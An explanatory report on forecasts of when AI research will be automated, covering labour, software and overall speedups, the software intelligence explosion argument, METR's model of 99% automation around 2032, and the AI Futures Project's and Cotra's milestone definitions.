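# The automation of AI research as a sequence of thresholds

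## How AI research is done and what it means to automate it

Automating AI research means gradually handing over to AI systems the work that makes AI systems more capable. That work includes writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try next and operating the very large computations that produce a new model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already give a growing share of it to their own models. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure that Kwa (2026) examines in a note for the evaluation group METR.

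Forecasters care about this handover because it could be self-reinforcing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which AI systems can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Those systems would build better AI systems, strengthening the workforce that builds the next ones. People therefore often ask when AI research will be automated, but whether a date can answer that question depends on what AI research consists of.

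### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher suspects that much of the text in her company's training data is too repetitive to be worth the computing power, and that a filter would help. She first has to turn the hunch into an experiment by deciding which pages to drop, what to compare, and how large a difference would matter. Someone then writes the filter, and the team trains several small models, some on the filtered text and some on the old mixture, dealing with bugs and failing machines along the way. Next, the team has to interpret the results. The filter may make a model better at mathematics but worse at conversation, and a gain in a small model may vanish in a larger one, so a promising result leads to bigger and more expensive tests. If the gain persists in those tests, the team uses the filter in the final training run, the long computation that produces the model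 the company releases.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described their work in much the same way, from forming hypotheses through designing and running experiments to analysing the results. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and all eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation. They differed widely on how far it would go. Two foresaw agents that would build experiments from a plain description, while one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. These forecasts predate the first reasoning models and are now of historical interest. Owen also reports from the interviews that setting the direction of research takes little of a researcher's time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds, and this observation has held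 up better than the forecasts. An AI system could therefore take over most of a researcher's hours while people still make many of the decisions that determine the outcome.

Later sources divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing the next idea). The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing problems and experiments worth pursuing.

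Getting the filter into the model took three inputs: the labour of the people who thought of it, built it and judged it; experiment compute, the computing power used to test it; and training compute, the computing power used for the final run. The final run is a modest part of the expense, though outsiders tend to assume it is the largest. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Its estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they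 probably account for a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending.

Researchers need a lot of computing power to learn whether a method still works at scale, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out. This is part of why experiments are so expensive. Labour and experiment compute also depend on each other, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). It is much less clear how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

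### Software progress and effective compute

A company can make a better model by using more computing power or by using it better. Forethought's example of the first is GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. The data filter is an example of the second, software progress, which means improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods with the same amount of computing power.

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much training compute it saves. If the filter lets a company match last year's capability with half of last year's training compute, the efficiency gain is a factor of two. Multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain gives effective compute, the amount a company would have needed to get the same result with the old software. A company that adopts the filter and also doubles its training compute quadruples its effective compute.

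The speed of software progress is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much compute a model took. Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and much of that probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. The gain from an algorithm can also depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale. If so, software progress depends more on computing power than its definition suggests.

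### Three speedups

In April 2026 Anthropic reported, based on a survey, that its new model, Mythos Preview, had raised staff productivity fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the number measured. Terms like "uplift" and "acceleration" are used for at least three different quantities, and a value of 4 for one corresponds to a much smaller value for another.

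The labour speedup is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work, without AI help, to be as productive as they are with it. It is four if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up and have every employee get four hours of work done in each hour, meetings and thinking included. Even if an employee correctly reports in a survey that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, the labour speedup may be far lower than four, because some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Redwood Research considers a fourfold increase in headcount much less useful than a staff that works four times as fast.

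Code statistics need even more care because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa estimates a labour speedup of about 2.8 from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. The true speedup is lower if the new code is wordier or much of it is barely useful, and higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

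The software speedup is how many times faster software progress goes because of AI help. It is smaller than the labour speedup because experiments need chips as well as people. A team that thinks and codes four times as fast soon has more ideas than its machines can test, though it can still gain by choosing its experiments better and wasting fewer of them on bugs. Redwood Research's central guess is that a labour speedup of 4 yields a software speedup of about 2.15. That guess depends on how much weight labour carries relative to compute, and the weights Redwood considers plausible give results between about 1.5 and 2.6.

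The overall progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, from all causes together, than they would without AI help. It is smaller still, because capabilities also improve when companies buy more chips and run larger training runs, which faster researchers do little to speed up. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to software, which reduces the 2.15 to roughly 1.75. That share is uncertain. If software progress multiplies effective compute by ten each year and training compute grows fourfold, the rate Epoch AI gave in 2025, then software accounts for a little over 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But across Epoch AI's interval for software progress, the share ranges from a third to nearly three-quarters.

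The distinctions have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the test as requiring that capabilities be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI's own work as the plausible cause. Because the test measures overall progress, Anthropic could report in the spring of 2026 that it was well short of such a doubling without contradicting Kwa's estimate that its researchers were already more than twice as productive. The labour figure is better for other purposes. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* prefers it in discussions of misaligned AI because it describes what the systems can do mostly independently of how scarce chips are.

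### Reinforcement learning and why its gains might flatten

Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from a change in how companies train models. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of human text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts large numbers of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 was the first. Epoch AI attributes o1's gains to the new method rather than to much more training compute, which makes them an example of software progress. OpenAI then scaled up the method, using ten times as much compute in this stage for o3, which followed four months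 later. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the shift to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning could grow that quickly because it started small. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. At tenfold growth every four months, $1 million becomes $1 billion after a year and $1 trillion after two. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 came to about $50 billion in total, roughly triple the year before. So reinforcement learning can grow faster than the rest of a company's computing for a while,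 but after that it can grow only as fast as the total. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought this limit might be about a year away.

The published curves, mostly for mathematics, suggest that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves capabilities by a roughly equal amount. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes twenty months where it used to take four, so the same improvements would arrive about a fifth as often. Each increase might also start to yield less, for instance because developers run short of suitable problems or because skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to other work. "Flattening" means that further scaling of reinforcement learning yields much smaller gains than before, but slower growth in compute can look much the same from outside. Epoch AI suggests that rapid progress could continue in either case, because better data and algorithms may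 have produced most of the gains so far.

### The two-date framing

One simple way to forecast AI progress is to compare two dates: when AI research is automated and when the gains from reinforcement learning flatten. If automation comes first, AI systems can look for the next source of improvement, and progress continues or speeds up. If the gains flatten first, progress slows while people still do the essential work, and automation may be delayed by years. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, offers an estimate relevant to the second date. The post predicts that if scaled-up reinforcement learning is driving the current pace, that scaling will last "probably not much more than another year".

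The framing reduces many trends to one comparison, but it works only if each side of the comparison has a date. In the data filter example, an AI system that writes the filter, trains the test models and reports the results has automated most of the labour, though the researcher still supplies the initial hunch and the final judgement. One forecaster might date automation from that system, while another would wait for one that has the hunches too. The AI Futures Project treats these as separate milestones that could be years apart. Someone who tracks the labour speedup would see it rise throughout the period and might find no natural place to put a date. "When will AI research be automated?" may therefore be one question or several, and a forecast that automation will win the race means something different in each case.

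## The case for treating automation as one date

Treating automation as one date makes sense only if one point in the handover matters far more than the rest. The natural candidate is when AI systems can do all of AI research. Until then they make human researchers more productive, but afterwards they are the workforce, and every improvement to them enlarges it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research, gives this as the reason many experts want to know when full automation will come.

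### A loop with no human step

Suppose AI systems do everything in the data filter project except supply the hunch and judge the final result. Doubling the number of systems would speed up the coding and testing, but the company would still wait for the same few people to have the next idea. Each improvement in AI would add less to the pace of research than the one before. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that this effect led earlier work on AI and economic growth to treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since slow progress on essential tasks limits overall growth even when other tasks speed up. Once AI does every essential step, that limit disappears. Doubling the number of AI systems then doubles the research labour, and their discoveries let the same chips run more of them.

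Forethought builds its argument on this closed loop. It calls systems that can replace any remote research worker "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA. These systems could pose research questions, design and run experiments, and refine the resulting models. Building chips and data centres is not remote work, so Forethought holds the amount of hardware fixed and asks how far software progress alone could go.

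The new workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first such systems might be inefficient. If they needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until efficiency improved.

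Size alone does not make progress accelerate, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles how many AI researchers the same hardware can run. The first doubling takes two papers, so a single researcher needs two months. If the second takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half, so progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Taken literally, the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow the growth at some point.

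The two cases differ in whether the research needed for each doubling more than doubles. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without extra hardware if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so at r = 3 it takes 63% as long and at r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer.

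Forecasters can estimate r today, because human researchers face the same diminishing returns. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises its guess for AI to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and the closed loop by assumption would not. The threshold of 1 lies well inside that range.

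Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Forethought's case for the date still holds, because progress could be fast even without an explosion. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a year, starting from AI systems that could already do all the research.

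### A date that forecasters can compare

A single date is also useful because forecasters can revise it and argue about it in the same terms. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, on the grounds that most scenarios that early would need a large breakthrough. It separately considers whether the year's evidence should raise the estimate for 2033.

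The AI Futures Project does the same with the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. When the update appeared on the forum LessWrong, another forecaster placed his own dates between those of two of its authors, then checked his numbers and found that he was close to one of them, a mistake that vaguer forecasts would have hidden.

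By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting this milestone from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from the speedup AI gives to coding, and from the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

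Dates matter most to people who have to prepare. Forethought wants strong information security, safeguards against misaligned AI and outside oversight in place before AI-led acceleration passes an agreed level, because clear signs of an explosion might come too late to act on. If a security programme takes two years, a company has to start it at least two years before that level is reached, so it needs a forecast.

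### How METR arrives at 2032

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is one of the easiest such forecasts to examine part by part. Kwa wrote it in about fifteen hours in February 2026. It simplifies the AI Futures Project's model, cutting the parameters from 33 to 8. He also wanted to avoid relying on trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the larger model, one assumption about that trend can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

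The model follows four quantities over time: human labour (L), computing power (C), software efficiency (S) and the share of research tasks that AI can do (f). Kwa sets the first two in advance. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Effective compute (C × S) determines the automated share through an S-shaped curve:

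f / (1 − f) = (C × S / H)^v

Here H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v describes how readily better AI turns into more automation. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The automated share then feeds back into research. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never hold anyone up, which leaves people free to spend all their time on the rest. Human labour on each remaining task rises to L / (1 − f), an application of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. The growth rate of software efficiency is then:

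(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, which raises the automated share, and the cycle repeats. Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges he calls "basically educated guesses". In the median run, the automated share passes 99% in 2032, though he gives the date as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

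A rough calculation shows where that year comes from. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. The table holds growth in effective compute constant at that rate and uses the middle of his ranges for the starting share (37.5%) and the steepness of the curve.

| Share of tasks automated | Multiplier on human labour | Date at a steady pace |
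|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | mid-2026 |
| 90% | 10 | early 2029 |
| 95% | 20 | late 2029 |
| 99% | 100 | late 2031 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | early 2034 |

The simulations reach 99% somewhat later because compute growth slows after 2029 and software gets harder to improve. But nothing special happens in the model at 99%. Choosing 95% instead would make the date about two years earlier, and choosing 99.9% would make it more than two years later.

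Reaching 99% automation does not close Forethought's loop either. People always keep some of the work, and Kwa notes that growth in the model can be faster than exponential only if its inputs also grow that fast. With α between about 0.1 and 0.35, the hundredfold multiplier on labour raises research output only 1.6-fold to fivefold compared with no automation. Kwa expects research output to rise between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, but growth in computing power accounts for more of that rise than growth in labour does. METR's forecast and Forethought's argument are therefore about different events, though both are called the automation of AI research.

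The date depends mostly on the steepness of the automation curve and on β, the rate at which software becomes harder to improve. A high β of 0.9 still gives a date around 2034, and Kwa finds that both parameters would have to be unfavourable to push it past 2036. The balance between labour and compute matters little, because both grow quickly. In the forum discussion of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, one commenter made shortages of labour or compute slow research more, which moved the date by only about two years. When the commenter then removed software progress, the model still reached 99% by 2045. Much of the forecast therefore follows from the assumed curve and the assumed growth in chips. Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Another commenter found the model's confidence in 99% before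 2040 implausible, and Kwa accepted that his overall views were more uncertain than its output.

The model also treats all research tasks as one kind of work and doesn't represent research taste separately. It counts the hunch behind the data filter as one more task that AI will be able to do once effective compute is high enough. Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and he leaves out superhuman taste. If taste improves more slowly than coding, his date is too early. If AI systems become much better than people at choosing experiments, progress after the date could be far faster than the model predicts, so he offers the model only as a forecast of when automation arrives.

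Evidence since February mostly points to an earlier date. Kwa had assumed that AI was multiplying research labour by between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026. In July, he estimated that coding agents alone had multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 in the second quarter. In the model, a multiplier of 2.5 corresponds to an automated share of 60%, compared with about 46% for that spring using the middle of his earlier ranges. If the curve is no steeper than he assumed, this correction brings the 99% date forward by only about eight months. The two multipliers are not exactly equivalent, because the model's is based on extra workers and the July estimate is based on faster ones, who are worth more.

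A steeper curve would make a bigger difference. The AI Futures Project tracks the coding speedup minus one, which corresponds to f / (1 − f) in Kwa's model but covers only coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that it doubles every five months, whereas Kwa's ranges imply a doubling every five to fourteen months for research as a whole. If all of research kept to Kokotajlo's pace, starting from his estimate of a twofold speedup in mid-2026, f would reach 99% in the spring of 2029. That date is probably too early, because coding is the easiest part of research to automate and the estimate rests partly on staff surveys.

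The other inputs also look a little low. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year in staff at leading companies and about 3.3-fold a year in chips. Their cited estimates for software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, compared with Kwa's fivefold, so that input could make the date earlier or later. None of these measurements covers the upper part of the curve, where the last few per cent of tasks may be much harder to automate than the first half.

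### Acceleration before the last task

The main objection to a single date is that AI could greatly speed up research long before it does all of it. Epoch AI concedes in a footnote to its task list that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could "start" well before full automation. If so, the date forecasters most want to know could come after the change they are trying to anticipate.

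Tadepalli formalises the objection with a model in which people always keep some tasks. In the model, progress can still accelerate indefinitely, with no growth in staff or chips, if the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks both rise quickly enough. As the human share shrinks, a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the ceiling they place on research. If each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both that ceiling and the efficiency of AI labour, people never become the limit.

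Tadepalli's central estimates meet both conditions. Each doubling of research raises the ceiling imposed by human tasks about elevenfold but makes AI labour only 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold improvement required. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, because the data are weak and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Even so, the ceiling rose fast enough in 85% of the simulations, and slow efficiency gains were the more common obstacle. This weakens the claim that the loop cannot sustain itself until no step needs a human.

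Defenders of a single date can reply that the early feedback is real but too weak to matter much. Cunningham and colleagues offer some support, estimating that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported speedups among engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared. By these estimates, AI is helping, but the help would fade without more people and chips. The calculation is rough, however, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. AI research could also reach the 15% threshold before full automation, while people still do part of the work.

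The reply is therefore stronger as a description of 2026 than as a forecast. A single date can still be a good approximation if the later stages of automation follow one another quickly. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than two and a half years at the steady pace in the table, and about a year and a half at Kokotajlo's pace. An error of that size matters little to someone planning for the 2040s, but a company with a two-year security programme could lose most of the time it has to finish it.

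## The case for a sequence of named milestones

Some forecasters divide the automation of AI research into stages, each with its own date and test. This lets them describe the period in which AI systems do most of the work while people still decide what is worth doing. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems master coding in March 2027, all of AI research by August and every other cognitive task by December. With separate dates, a forecaster can be right about coding but wrong about research, and can revise one date without changing the other.

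### What each milestone requires

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the exact definitions behind the scenario. A company with 1,000 researchers has a superhuman coder once 5% of its computing power could run 30,000 copies of an AI system, each finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The system does not have to supply the hunch behind a project like the data filter, or judge the project's results.

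A superhuman AI researcher has to do those things too. The speed and the number of copies stay the same, but they now apply to the whole job of the best human researcher.

A superintelligent AI researcher is much better at research than the AI at the previous milestone, but no faster or more numerous. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the gap between the AI and a company's best researcher to be twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher were worth four median ones, the AI would have to be worth sixteen of the best. Artificial superintelligence meets roughly the same standard on every cognitive task.

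In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with an easier headline milestone. An Automated Coder only has to do as much coding by itself, on 5% of the company's computing power, as the human coders would do without AI. It no longer has to be thirty times as fast or run in thirty times the numbers, which makes a real difference to the date. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long it would take to go from a coder of human cost and speed to one that met both of those requirements. At the 2024 pace of progress, their medians were about seven and six months, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch said thirteen and a half.

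The project kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" but lowered that bar as well. The AI must now match the research taste of a human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher, using up to 1% of the company's computing power, and it must also qualify as an Automated Coder. It no longer has to be thirty times as fast or as numerous. Forecasts of this milestone from 2025 and 2026 therefore refer to different levels of capability, and the lower bar alone should make the date in the 2026 forecast somewhat earlier.

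Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might fall short of this milestone because it was mediocre at another job, such as law. In the project's test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The project's forecasts for this milestone are weaker than those for coding because its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

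Ajeya Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) bases its milestones on what would happen if the people doing the work left. In every industry so far, output would stop. Tractors have raised harvests enormously, but they would stand idle without farmers. "Adequacy" is the first point at which AI systems could make any progress by themselves, however slow. "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. "Supremacy" comes when progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only weakens the computer's play. Applying these three tests to both AI research and AI production (chips, chip factories, their suppliers and power plants) gives six milestones.

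OpenAI has named its milestones after jobs. In September 2026 it declared that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern normally works under supervision, so OpenAI could have reached the first goal and still need all of its human researchers. The second goal could mean anything from Cotra's adequacy to a superhuman AI researcher, depending on how good a researcher OpenAI has in mind.

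### What the tests compare

Several of these tests imagine a company losing its people, but they compare its progress afterward with different baselines. Suppose AI doubles the progress a company's people make, from 50 units to 100. The AI reaches parity if it could make more than 50 units without the people. Cotra had earlier defined full automation more strictly, as the point at which dismissing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. By that test, the AI alone has to make more than 75 units.

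If better AI lets the same people make 200 units, parity still requires only 50, because people without AI are no faster than before, but the stricter test now requires 150. The Automated Coder test resembles parity in this respect, since AI passes it when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. Such tests of preference compare AI with people who have no AI, while tests of slowdown compare it with people who have the same AI, and good tools make people harder to replace. A company could therefore prefer its AI to its staff for years and still lose a great deal of output by letting the staff go.

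Forecasters disagree about how long that period would last. Cotra describes the 25% test as only somewhat beyond parity. In the Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028. He gave a 26% chance of reaching a stricter milestone by the same date, at which dismissing all human staff would slow research by only about 5%. On those numbers, if parity arrives by the end of 2028, full automation probably does too.

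The superhuman coder test instead compares each copy of the AI with the best individual coder, regardless of the company's preferences. A system that could do all of a company's coding at an ordinary human pace would fail, even if the company would rather lose its coders than the system.

No company will dismiss its researchers to find out whether it has passed one of these tests, so forecasters have to infer the answer. Cotra thinks AI could reach even the adequacy milestone without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to systems that could barely do it. In April 2026, her best guess was that AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached the milestone.

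Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. If two definitions lie three years apart, choosing the harder one adds a tenth to a thirty-year forecast but more than doubles a two-year one. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter in which she introduced the milestones, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, thought parity could take a couple more, and expected supremacy within another year. Her forecast for what many people would call the automation of AI research is therefore about two, four or five years, depending on the milestone.

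Definitions matter for distant forecasts too. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, a gap of about seven decades that few people would expect.

### Why coding and research taste are separate stages

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to be automated first because it is easier to teach. Examples of code are plentiful, and a program can check whether new code works. It is much harder to check whether someone chose the right experiment, and finding out may take months.

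Greenblatt saw the difference when he gave AI agents several large projects in early 2026, using nearly the same set-up for each. On two software projects that might take people between 3 and 30 person-years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. On the software projects, they could recover from bad decisions by writing tests and correcting their work until it passed, but a badly chosen experiment uses up scarce computing power before anyone discovers the mistake.

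Further gains in coding help research less and less because experiments need chips, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to the choice of experiments. They also believe the best possible taste would be worth at least a thousand times more than that of the best people. The survey was small and conducted among friends, and the thousandfold figure is a judgement unsupported by measurement.

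The better the AI's taste is when it masters coding, the less time people's judgement will remain essential. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, so it would only have to improve from the median to the level of the best. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results suggesting that this gap had already narrowed. The evaluation group P-Zero Research had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at taste, though only on problems with checkable answers, where AI does best.

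AI progress may not have to wait for systems with excellent research taste. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, where AIs that engineer quickly but have ordinary judgement would already help a lot. The case for separate stages is therefore better evidence of what people will still be doing at each stage than of a long delay between stages.

### How to date the gap between two milestones

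Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the time between milestones in two steps. They first estimate how long people would need to get from one to the next without AI help, using a fixed supply of chips. They then divide by the software speedup, which rises as the AI approaches the next milestone. Throughout, they assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

They consider four possibilities for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which would leave no gap. They give a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training tasks that require no more computing power than before, which people would take about two years to build. They give a 30% chance that the new training needs much more computing power, so developers would first have to spend about five years making their methods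 more efficient. The remaining 30% covers a scientific obstacle, such as the lack of any good way to grade research, which they guess would also take about five years to overcome. For the cases with a gap, their median estimate is four years, with an 80% interval from one and a half to ten.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times as fast, but most of that gain disappears because experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about them. The rest comes from using the chips better. A company could give all its chips to its best project for a while, since new code would always be ready to run. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they spoil a run, and test more in each experiment. They multiply their guesses for these effects, with a deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and get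 an overall speedup of 5.8, which they reduce to 5. For a superhuman AI researcher, they settle on 25.

At a constant speedup of 5, four years of human work would take 0.8 years, and at 25 it would take 0.16. If the speedup grows from 5 to 25 by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the work would take about 0.4 years. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to a little over 0.3 years, or four months, which is close to the simulation's result of 0.3 years. The same method gives the other gaps.

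| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Software speedup, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

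The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that reaching an automated median researcher takes about ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that reaching a superhuman one takes five more. That second step increases cumulative research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large on their scale of ability, so cumulative research has to grow by half twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 more years.

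The method lets a critic replace any number and see how the date changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the numbers are guesses, and some are poorly supported even as guesses. When they extended the calculation behind the speedup of 5 to a superhuman AI researcher, it gave a speedup of 417. They found that implausible and relied instead on surveys of researchers, which pointed to about 25. If the calculation exaggerates that much at one milestone, it may also exaggerate at the one before, and starting with a speedup of 2.5 instead of 5 would add several months to the first gap. They are also extremely uncertain about the later gaps, and their 80% interval for the last one runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work.

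The AI Futures Project's later model, from December 2025, simulates the whole sequence in one run and lets the supply of chips grow. It also uses how fast past AI systems moved through the human range on other skills to estimate how quickly taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures implied that each doubling of the speedup would take about 30% less time than the one before. In the later model's median case, with better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, although doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

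### How the forecasts have moved

The dates for these milestones moved later during 2025 and then much earlier during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
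| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |

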